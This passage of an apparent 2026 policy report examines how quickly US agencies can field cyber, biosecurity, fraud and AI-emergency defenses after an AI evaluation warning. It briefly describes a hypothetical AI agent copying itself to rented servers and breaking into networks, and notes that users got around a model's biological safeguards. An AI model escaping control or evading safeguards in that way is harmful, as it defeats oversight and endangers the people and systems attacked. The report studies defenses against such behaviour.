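The inspector general's figures predate the Mythos announcement and cover settings, not security updates. An agency that put off a settings change in a quiet year might act faster on a flaw that criminals were using. A 2024 analysis by the security firm Bitsight found that federal agencies were more likely than other organizations to fix flaws in CISA's catalog on time, which is some evidence that deadlines help.

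Three days would still be a big change from normal practice. Verizon's 2025 breach report found that organizations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws it tracked in equipment at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls. The median repair took 32 days.

Agencies also have to know what equipment they own before they can tell whether outsiders can reach it. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), published in September, examined 22 large civilian agencies that had to list their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, only seven met all the requirements. Agencies cited technical problems, limited resources and competing priorities. GAO also partly blamed the White House budget office, which had not issued guidance for fiscal year 2026. In another 2026 letter, GAO noted that some agencies had still not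 fully adopted a network-monitoring program that CISA started in 2012.

CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in 2026 than in January 2025, and in September it was preparing to bring in about 250 (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026). That would replace about a quarter of the loss. New employees also need time to learn the work, so the agency will probably be short of experienced people to help when the deadlines begin.

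CISA's role in AI policy has also shrunk. It was absent from the AI task force that the White House set up in early October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). In late November, the White House was reorganizing its cyber offices after a change of leadership (Federal News Network, 2026, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident*). The FinCEN incident affected the Treasury, which leads work on the clearinghouse. Hackers had also broken into a Homeland Security information network over the summer, and GAO was expected to criticize the department for telling Congress late (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*). It is unclear whether AI played any part in either incident.

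The directive leaves many systems uncovered, including the water systems attacked over the summer. In July, attackers disrupted water operations by changing the passwords on industrial controllers and disconnecting them, according to GAO. Faster patching of federal computers would not have helped those utilities, and attackers can change a password without exploiting a software flaw. A coalition has since urged CISA to write a directive for industrial equipment (Starks, *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, 2026), but that directive would cover only equipment that federal agencies own.

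### Competing readings of the record

Defenders of the government can argue that it moved unusually fast. CISA changed the patching rules for every civilian agency in 64 days, only 41 days after its regular funding resumed. By contrast, its rule on reporting cyber incidents was still unfinished after almost 56 months. FedRAMP brought forward its rules for cloud suppliers within a week.

The comparison with rulemaking is fair, but CISA has issued directives much faster. In December 2020 it ordered agencies to disconnect compromised SolarWinds software on the day the breach became public. That order dealt with a known intrusion into a particular product, while the 2026 directive set a general policy in response to a forecast. The 180 days that agencies then had to prepare are harder to defend.

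Another interpretation is that Project Glasswing deserves most of the credit. Its participants had the model from the start and could repair their own products without a new law or contract. Axios reported that most of them used it to look for flaws in their own networks. Anthropic offered $100 million in free use, as much as Congress had put into CISA's emergency response fund over five years.

Project Glasswing probably did more than the government to protect major software in the first two months, if only because the government had not yet issued its directive. But the project favored organizations with skilled security teams, and firms that protect infrastructure such as water and power did not seem well represented in it in April. It also left customers to install the repairs themselves. CISA's directive tries to speed up that step, but only in federal agencies.

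The warning may have been overstated. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The AI Security Institute's test also left room for doubt because it included no active defenders.

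If Epoch AI is right, the patching directive was a better response than the clearinghouse. The directive addresses faster exploitation, which leaves less time to install a repair for a known flaw, whereas the main reason for a clearinghouse is a surge of newly discovered flaws. The finding would not make the government look much faster. If the model was seven months ahead of the trend in April 2026, the trend would have brought the same abilities in about November, and the agencies' repair deadlines start in December.

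## Which defenses could be in place within months

An agency can have a defense working within weeks of an evaluation warning if it already has the power, the money and a finished product. If any of these is missing, the wait is usually a year or more. The table places each defense by how long a comparable effort took, or by its official deadline.

| Fielding time | Defense | Threat | Precedent |
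|---|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Patch exposed federal systems or take them offline | Cyberattack | Ivanti gateways, 2024: 48 hours to disconnect |
| Days to weeks | Ship stockpiled medical supplies | Biological attack | New York, September 2001: about seven hours |
| Days to weeks | Look for a known virus in sewage | Biological attack | Bird flu, 2024: about seven weeks |
| Days to weeks | Apply an existing law to a new AI method | Fraud | Calls with AI-generated voices, 2024: 18 days |
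| Days to weeks | Delete harmful code from private computers under a warrant | AI agents outside control | Hacked email servers, 2021: about six weeks |
| Months | Change security settings across agencies | Cyberattack | Order of December 2024: six months allowed, most agencies still short after 14 |
| Months | Expand factory output of masks | Biological attack | 3M's US output, 2020: about fourfold in a year |
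| Months | Make banks refund fraud victims | Fraud | Britain, 2024: about ten months from final rules |
| Years | Screen DNA orders as a condition of research funding | Biological attack | First US framework April 2024, full force October 2027 |
| Years | Screen all DNA orders by law | Biological attack | No US law yet |
| Years | Replace old government systems | Cyberattack | Ten critical systems named in 2019, most still in use in 2025 |
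| Years | Move to quantum-resistant encryption | Cyberattack | US deadlines from 2030 to 2035 |
| Years | Detect unknown pathogens automatically | Biological attack | Replacement for US air samplers canceled in 2014 |

Most of the fast defenses switch something off or repurpose an existing tool, while most of the slow ones replace or build something. There are exceptions. Stockpiled supplies arrive within hours because the government paid for them years earlier. Requiring DNA orders to be screened as a condition of funding needs no new law and little purchasing, yet it has taken years because the technical standards were missing and a new president changed the policy.

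### Repairing networks and replacing them

CISA has several times given agencies only days to act. On December 17, 2021, it gave them until December 23 to address a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into thousands of products. On January 31, 2024, it gave them 48 hours to disconnect remote-access gateways made by the company Ivanti. Its June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, makes three days the standard deadline for the worst flaws.

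Log4j also showed that a defense can be slow even when the order for it is quick. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. A federal review board concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would stay in use for a decade or longer, partly because many organizations did not know which of their products contained Log4j. Disconnecting a system avoids the wait for a repair, but its users then have to do without it. A small water company, unlike a large one, may not have enough staff to run its pumps by hand.

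Three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, California's cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC, published a bulletin advising public bodies on how to respond. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) recommended that they immediately change default passwords, require a second proof of identity at login and take administrators' login pages off the public internet. Within 30 to 90 days, they should patch critical flaws faster and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. The bulletin listed better detection and help for poorly funded organizations as "longer term." Nobody has published how many organizations followed these recommendations. The bulletin warned that public bodies patch slowly because the public suffers when their systems are down.

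Replacing an old system takes far longer than repairing one. In 2019 GAO identified the ten critical federal systems most in need of modernization, which were 8 to 51 years old and together cost about $337 million a year to run. Three of the ten agencies had no documented plan to replace their system, and only two had a complete plan. By early 2025 agencies had finished replacing fewer than half of the systems. The IRS's main file of individual taxpayers dates from the 1960s, and a project to replace it began in 2009 and was still unfinished in 2025. An evaluation warning would not shorten such a project much, because engineers have to move decades of records and rules without interrupting refunds or benefits.

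Encryption has a similar problem on a larger scale. Most secure connections start with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and lets a recipient check who sent a message. A large enough quantum computer could break the common forms of it. No such computer is known to exist, but the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a June 22 executive order, warned that adversaries may be collecting American data now to decrypt later.

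The order gives agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key agreement in their most important systems and until the end of 2031 to protect digital signatures, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From Strategy to Implementation*. Two days after the order, OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) set out five phases, starting with inventories in 2026 and 2027 and ending with the last systems in 2035. Agencies had to send the White House their plans by October 22, and it does not appear to have published them. So in late 2026 most of the work was still planning. In 2024, before the schedule was sped up, the White House estimated that the migration would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding national security systems.

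Finding the encryption takes much of the time because it sits inside door-badge readers, cloud services and equipment that suppliers no longer update. OMB told agencies to prioritize replacing or retiring systems that cannot run the new methods, but those systems face the same replacement delays as the rest of the government's old technology. The switch can be much faster where a few companies control both ends of a connection. Google turned on quantum-resistant key agreement by default in Chrome in 2024, and by late 2025 the network company Cloudflare found that it protected more than half of the human traffic on its network.

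Officials set their dates on the assumption that the danger will come from a quantum computer. AI might sooner find a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers, which is why the NSA reportedly asked two AI companies to pause their cryptography research in December 2026. AI might also find a weakness in one of the new methods. The best protection against both is what OMB calls cryptographic agility, in which programmers keep the choice of method in a settings file instead of writing it into the program, so that administrators can change it without new software. An agency that can do this might respond to a broken method in weeks, although it would still need a sound one to switch to.

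### Screening DNA orders

Someone who uses an AI model to design or rebuild a virus still has to make it. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, so those companies can check the order and the buyer. This check would work even if a user got past the model's own safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that people it described as working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, though it did not claim that they meant harm.

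The US government first published guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010 as a voluntary best practice, and the industry turned it into its own standards, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI moved the government toward making screening a condition of research funding. On April 29, 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under which researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from companies that followed the framework. The companies' duties began on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

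Nine days after that, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on November 5, 2026, about 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. The new policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027, about three and a half years after the first framework.

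The new policy is stricter than the old one, which relied on companies to vouch for themselves. A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has tested. It must also verify the customer, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that verified software has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

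*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that experts quoted in the journal *Science* welcomed the policy but pointed to its gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 units from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering DNA at all. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money to do all that is required of it in a short time. NIST has also warned that current tools may miss dangerous sequences designed by AI. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-altered toxin genes got past screening software, and that updates then caught about 97 percent of the most dangerous versions. Software makers needed only months for that repair because the screening systems already existed.

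The largest gap is that laboratories and individuals without federal funding can still buy from any supplier, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. No single federal law on biosecurity carries penalties, apart from the program that controls a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to make clear that agencies may regulate DNA synthesis beyond federally funded work, possibly under the statute behind that list. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in an open letter (*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published by GEN).

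Funding conditions may influence suppliers they do not legally bind. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt American screening to keep American customers, even without a treaty. Suppliers that already screen university orders may also find it simplest to screen all orders. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, so partial coverage helps less here than it does with seat belts.

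A law would close that gap more slowly. Bills are pending in both chambers, and NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in 2027, with a one-year deadline for the Commerce Department to write the rules. If both steps went to plan, binding rules would come in 2028, but CISA's overdue incident-reporting rule suggests they would come later. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio is working to a similar timeline. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030.

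### Watching for pathogens and protecting people

If screening fails, the next defense is to detect an outbreak early. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a national program in September 2020 to test sewage for the COVID-19 virus. The network later let the agency look for other diseases quickly. The government confirmed bird flu in dairy cattle on March 25, 2024, and by May 14 the CDC was publishing flu readings from about 600 sewage sites. The test could detect the broad family of flu viruses but could not show whether a reading came from people, cattle or discarded milk.

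A contract dispute can interrupt even a working network. When the CDC moved the sewage testing to a new company in September 2023, the previous contractor protested and testing paused at about a quarter of the sites.

Sewage tests of this kind find only what they are designed to find. Detecting a new pathogen means reading all the genetic material in a sample and recognizing what does not belong, and no country does this routinely across its whole population. The American experience with air samplers is discouraging. In 2003 the government set up BioWatch, a network of outdoor samplers, in major cities within months, using filters that staff collected by hand. DHS spent years on an automated replacement and canceled it in April 2014. In 2015 GAO found that the department lacked reliable information on what the existing samplers could detect. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026)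 start from failures like these in monitoring systems in their chapter of *Deterrence by Resilience*. They treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test and call for systems that are always ready.

Masks and other protective equipment have an advantage over tests and drugs because they work against a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. Supplies already in a warehouse also arrive quickly. On September 11, 2001, the national stockpile's first shipment reached New York about seven hours after officials ordered it. But the stockpile has held too few masks. Officials distributed about 85 million N95 masks, which filter fine particles, during the 2009 flu pandemic and largely did not replace them. In early 2020 the stockpile had roughly 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks that the health department thought a severe pandemic would require.

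Factories could not make up that shortfall in time. 3M raised its US output from 22 million masks a month in January 2020 to about 95 million by the end of the year. At that rate, the company would need about three years to make 3.5 billion. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would reduce the number needed, but hospitals would have to fit them and train staff before an outbreak. A vaccine would come later still. The first COVID-19 vaccine was developed in record time, and it still took 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorization in the United States.

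### Fraud and persuasion

Agencies can act quickly against AI-driven fraud when an existing law covers it. On January 21, 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law that bans most calls using such voices without consent. The ruling took effect immediately because it interpreted the law rather than adding to it. The commission also acted against the phone company that had carried the calls, which later paid $1 million.

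The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can already sue over deceptive business practices. Since April 2024, a rule has also allowed penalties for impersonating a company or a government agency, but it took about 27 months from the first request for comments. The Treasury can act through banks, as it did in November 2024 when it told them how to recognize fraud that uses AI-generated images and voices and asked them to mark such cases in the suspicious transaction reports they already file. None of these measures stops a criminal abroad from calling, so their effect depends on phone companies and banks blocking the call or the payment.

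Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money, normally up to £85,000, and they may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. The delay protects people whether the voice on the phone is human or artificial. American banks have no general duty to refund customers for payments they were tricked into authorizing.

Persuasion is much harder to regulate. The First Amendment protects most political argument in the United States, including argument written by AI, so no agency could lawfully order a chatbot to be less persuasive. Officials can act against fraud, or against foreign governments that hide behind false identities. In July 2024 the Justice Department used court warrants to search 968 accounts on the social network X that it linked to a Russian operation using AI-generated profiles, and it seized two web domains.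 X suspended the accounts. The government has since lost some of the staff for this work, because the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February 2025.

The European Commission has a broader power under the EU's Digital Services Act. In a serious crisis, it can require very large platforms to assess and reduce their contribution to the threat, for up to three months at a time. The Commission does not appear to have used this power, so nobody knows how quickly it would work.

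### AI agents outside control

Suppose an AI agent has copied itself to rented servers and is breaking into other companies' computers. The quickest help would probably come from private companies. The agent's developer can cut off any access it still has to the developer's services, and the cloud company can close the account under its terms of service. Both can act within hours, without a government order. CISA can order federal agencies to block the agent's traffic. It can also require an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable system that matters to critical infrastructure, so that CISA can warn the owner.

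Officials would normally need a judge's approval to act on private computers. On April 9, 2021, a court let the FBI delete code that hackers had left on hundreds of privately owned American email servers. Microsoft had disclosed the underlying flaw about six weeks earlier, on March 2. The FBI did not ask the owners first, and deleting the code did not repair the flaw. To get a warrant against an AI agent, prosecutors would need to show that the agent's files were evidence of a crime or a tool for one, and it might be unclear who had committed the crime. No court appears to have ruled on such a warrant.

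No American statute clearly lets an agency order a cloud company to switch off a domestic AI system because it is out of control. The emergency powers over exports and foreign transactions are poorly suited to a case that happens entirely inside the country. If copies of the system run abroad, American officials depend on other governments to shut them down. Eight countries together took down the criminal botnet Emotet in January 2021, after an investigation that began in 2018. An AI agent that could move to new servers in minutes would leave governments much less time to act.

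### What a pilot study suggests about improvising

Governments seem worse placed to handle this last threat than the others. An August 2026 pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues is an early attempt to measure the difference. The team wrote crisis scenarios for biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control over AI and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each threat, they varied three conditions, such as whether someone intended the harm and whether many people had access to the model. This let them cover a wide range of possible crises without guessing which was most likely.

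In the study, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each scenario, raters asked whether the capability was needed, whether a competent government could field it in time without specific preparation, and whether any substitute existed. They then scored its effect and its harm to others on three-point scales.

| Scenario class | Gap between capabilities needed and those a government could improvise |
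|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological attack | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 36% |

These figures quantify the team's finding that existing institutions partly cover biological and cyber crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the whole response. The biological scenarios had few capabilities without substitutes. Mobilizing institutions and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried, which is encouraging because neither requires buying anything.

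The numbers are weak evidence, because the team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities and did the rating itself. Results also varied about as much within a class of scenario as between classes. The study assumed a generically competent government, but CISA is short of staff, so the American gap for cyberattacks may be wider than 36 percent. Still, the ordering is consistent with existing law, since federal agencies have used public health and network security powers many times but have no tested power over an escaped AI agent.

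### Three defenses against a six-month warning

The timing model adds up the time each step takes from escalation to deployment and compares the total with the warning time. This example assumes a warning time of 26 weeks and covers three defenses, each responding to a different test result. In the first, CISA orders agencies to disconnect exposed gateways. In the second, the health department buys masks for hospital staff from existing manufacturers. In the third, Congress requires all DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The figures are in weeks and are assumed unless the text below the table gives a source.

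| Step | Disconnect gateways | Buy masks | Screen DNA by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Legal authority | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| Money | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Contract | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Deployment | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| **Fielding time** | **5** | **46** | **108** |
| Compared with 26 weeks | 21 early | 20 late | 82 late |

CISA already has the authority to order the gateways and the agencies already have the staff, so most of the five weeks would go to deployment. Even if deployment took 15 weeks instead of three, the agencies would still finish nine weeks before the deadline.

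Whether the masks arrive in time depends on how quickly Congress approves the money. The 31 weeks are how long Congress took to act on the Zika request in 2016. The other steps add up to 15 weeks, so the masks arrive in time only if the money comes within 11. If Congress acted as fast as it did on the COVID-19 request in 2020, about two weeks, the masks would arrive in 17 weeks, nine weeks early. Officials can gain a little more time by choosing suppliers while Congress debates. If that cut the contract step from four weeks to one (also assumed), the masks would still arrive in time if the money took up to 14 weeks.

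DNA screening would be late because of the time needed to establish legal authority. Of the 78 weeks, 52 are the one-year limit that NTI proposes for the Commerce Department's rule, and 26 are an assumed time for Congress to pass the law. The rule alone would take twice the 26-week warning time. Even the 78-week estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that NIST gets its money while the rule is in progress. Requiring screening through funding conditions would also take too long, since the 2026 policy takes 340 days, about 49 weeks, to phase in after publication. Within 26 weeks, officials could at most ask suppliers that already screen to look for a newly identified sequence.

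All of this assumes six months of warning, and the Mythos case suggests that a warning can be much shorter. By April 22, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Reuters was reporting that unauthorized users had reached it through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic cut off their access, and Cal-CSIC did not connect them to any attack. If a thief had begun using the model at that point, the five-week order to disconnect gateways would have been three weeks late. To act in time, officials would have had to decide within days and give agencies 48 hours, as they did with Ivanti.

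## Doing the slow steps before the warning

Officials don't need a test result to negotiate a price, write a rule or ask Congress for a power. If they finish these steps early, they only have to start the response when a warning comes. The table shows how many weeks two defenses from the six-month example would take to field if officials had completed some steps beforehand.

| Finished before the warning | Buy masks | Screen DNA by law |
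|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 108 |
| Contract | 42 | 108 |
| Money | 15 | 108 |
| Contract and money | 11 | 108 |
| Law and rule | 46 | 30 |

The warning time in that example was 26 weeks. An advance contract would barely speed up the masks, because most of the delay comes from waiting for Congress to approve the money. Passing the DNA law and writing its rule early would save 78 weeks, but screening would still be four weeks late because suppliers would need all 26 weeks of the warning to put it in place. To have screening ready in time, the law would have to require suppliers to install the software in advance, so that only its settings need tightening after the warning.

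### Contracts signed in advance

After Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a 2006 law requiring the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to arrange contracts for disaster supplies and services in advance. Under most of these contracts, a company agrees to terms, the government promises to buy a stated minimum, and officials order more when a disaster comes. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could do the same with several firms that monitor water utilities for intruders. It would hold the competition for these contracts before any warning and could place orders the day after one, if it had money in its budget or a standing emergency fund.

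FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers committed about $4.5 billion through advance contracts after three hurricanes and the California wildfires in 2017, according to GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018). Advance contracts accounted for 46 percent of all federal contract spending on the hurricanes up to May 2018.

Some of the contracts guaranteed less than they seemed to. GAO found that FEMA's contracts for tarps to cover damaged roofs mentioned up to 150,000 tarps within 96 hours, but the small businesses that held them did not have to meet that target because FEMA did not expect them to store tarps. FEMA then signed two emergency contracts, but neither company supplied the tarps FEMA needed. Similarly, a company hired to protect 1,000 utilities can protect only as many as its available technicians and equipment allow, so the government may have to pay it to keep some technicians and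 equipment on standby.

Agencies also have to maintain their advance contracts. FEMA's main contracts for helping disaster survivors were due to end in May 2014, but officials had not finished revising the requirements. They extended the old contracts and then awarded a new, noncompetitive contract that ran until May 2018. FEMA has since carried out all nine recommendations from GAO's 2018 audit.

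State and local governments have made less use of the idea. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2026) found that six of 16 selected state, local and tribal governments had signed advance contracts for clearing debris. One said its contractor started within 48 hours of a disaster. But Hurricane Helene quickly overwhelmed another's contractors in 2024, and some companies left a state with low agreed prices unserved to work in one that paid more. A cyberattack on utilities across the country could cause the same shortage of contractors.

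Officials from three governments without such contracts told GAO they could not pay a company a fee just to be available. Officials from two of the three believed their state's law barred contracts they might never use. Many water utilities belong to towns with the same problems. One state let its towns order from the state's own contract, and a federal agency could offer utilities a similar arrangement.

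### Rules and orders written in advance

An agency can finish drafting a rule before a warning and issue it as an interim final rule afterward. This saves weeks of writing, but the agency would still have to show good cause for skipping public comment. A judge might reasonably ask why officials had the draft for a year without asking for comments.

An agency could take a standby rule through ordinary notice and comment before a threat appears, with duties that begin only when a named official makes a specified finding. Such a rule could, for example, require utilities to be able to run their systems by hand, without revealing any particular flaw to attackers. But the agency would need a suitable statute and perhaps several years, and companies could challenge the rule in court before anyone had used it.

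Drafting in public helped FedRAMP bring forward its rules for cloud suppliers. European regulators also did some work early by approving "mock-up" pandemic flu vaccines built around one strain, so that a manufacturer could later substitute the strain that was spreading. The EU cleared two such vaccines for swine flu in late September 2009, less than four months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, though the manufacturers still had to make the doses.

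*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts that they could adopt quickly in a crisis. The texts would include agreed red lines for unacceptable AI risks.

### Laws that tie a finding to a power or to money

Congress can also decide in advance that a particular finding releases money. Under the Project BioShield Act of 2004, the health department can buy treatments from a special reserve once the homeland security secretary determines that a biological or other agent is a material threat to the population, even if nobody is sick yet. A similar law for AI could let a finding by the NSA or CAISI release money for defenses.

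Congress gave the BioShield reserve about $5.6 billion for ten years, which paid for smallpox vaccine and anthrax drugs. But for the first large contract, the money was ready long before the product. In 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services agreed to pay VaxGen $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine, then canceled the contract two years later when VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a trial.

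In 2017 the World Bank tried a more automatic trigger, selling bonds and insurance that would pay poor countries during an epidemic once deaths and spread passed fixed levels. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people without triggering a payment, because the rules required at least 20 deaths in a second country. COVID-19 triggered a payment of about $196 million, but not until April 2020, partly because the rules required a 12-week wait.

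For AI, the closest proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on July 23, 2026. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Officials could therefore probably act on a test result if they showed that the risk was imminent, whereas the shutdown bill requires an incident outside testing.

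The bill would also give the Commerce Department 180 days to write each of three rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to two House committees on the day of its introduction. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes another draft bill, from June, that would require outside auditors to refer violations to the attorney general when a catastrophe seemed imminent. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus on AI and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

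### If-then commitments

AI companies already use triggers of this kind. In an if-then commitment, a developer specifies a dangerous capability and what it will do once a model has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, gives the example of a company that promises tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. That May, for example, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model needed them.

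Mengesha and colleagues point out that the first proponents of committing in advance to specific responses had governments in mind. For example, the US government could commit that if two official testers find that a publicly available model can take over a small company's network, CISA will issue a prepared directive within a day, release emergency money within three days and order monitoring for the most exposed utilities within a week.

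Such a promise is much harder for a government to make than it is for a company. A developer can add safeguards to its own model whenever it likes, but a government needs legal authority to impose duties on others and an appropriation to pay for help. In the example, CISA could issue the directive today, but Congress would probably have to change the conditions for using the money. A new president can also drop a predecessor's commitment, as happened with the DNA screening framework.

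Governments also depend on companies for much of the evidence. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Companies can also revise their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it changed its policy so that any slowdown depends on what its rivals verifiably do.

The closest equivalents in force do not commit governments to a specific defense. The NSA's classified benchmark can get officials early access to a model but does not trigger any particular defense, and the EU's AI Act allows restrictions but does not require them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes adding capability tests, thresholds and planned safeguards to China's emergency law, which already separates preparation and early warning from response.

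### Named decision-makers and exercises

A trigger is useless if nobody knows who should act on it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of AI crisis now and checking which contacts it has with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. This would cost very little. They cite Chatham House's finding that governments built such networks only during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19, when they already needed them.

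California has taken one step by having frontier AI developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Federal responsibilities are less clear. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, experts told Geller (2026) that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. In November, CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*.

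The government also has a six-level scale for ranking cyber incidents, from "white" to "black" (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). The scale helps agencies agree quickly on how serious an attack is, but it has no obvious place for a dangerous capability that nobody has used.

Exercises show whether such plans work. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular AI emergency drills in 2024, and West and Gologorsky (2026), in *Train as you fight*, want agencies to hold realistic, military-style cyber exercises because blind spots go unnoticed in written plans. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, advising developers to run drills and score the severity of incidents. It focuses more on AI systems that act without instructions than on people who misuse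 them.

Officials could prepare for an evaluation warning with a simple exercise. They would take an old result, such as the AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos Preview, and name the person who would decide on a response and the statute, budget account and contract they would use. Any item they couldn't name would show them which step to finish first.

Governments may find a weakness without fixing it. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu virus arriving from China and infecting 110 million Americans. The draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge and shortages of money and equipment. COVID-19 reached the country about three months later, and many of the same problems appeared.

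Boston's hospitals had practiced for mass casualties before the marathon bombing of 2013, and every wounded person who reached one alive survived. Skilled surgeons and short distances helped, but hospital managers could also fix the problems they found in drills themselves, while the officials in Crimson Contagion needed money from Congress.

### Disputed thresholds and false alarms

Whether a model has met a trigger is open to dispute. Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That result would have called for action under a rule that required one success but not under a rule that required five, and a company facing a costly order would argue for the second rule. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves a lot of room for such disputes, because its test for whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough includes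 weighing the model's expected benefits.

Exact numerical thresholds would settle many disputes, but a precise rule can miss a real emergency, as happened with the Ebola bonds. Another option is to use several thresholds. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a hypothetical government-led project, recommends that developers be required to report a capability well before its risks become unacceptable, and that these reporting thresholds be set very cautiously while the science of testing is immature. A low threshold is easier to accept if it leads only to a report or a second test.

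False alarms can do harm even when officials act in good faith. In 1976, after a swine flu outbreak at an army base, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the program in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government, criticized officials for deciding to give everyone the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. Officials could have made the vaccine first and waited for more evidence before deciding whether to use it.

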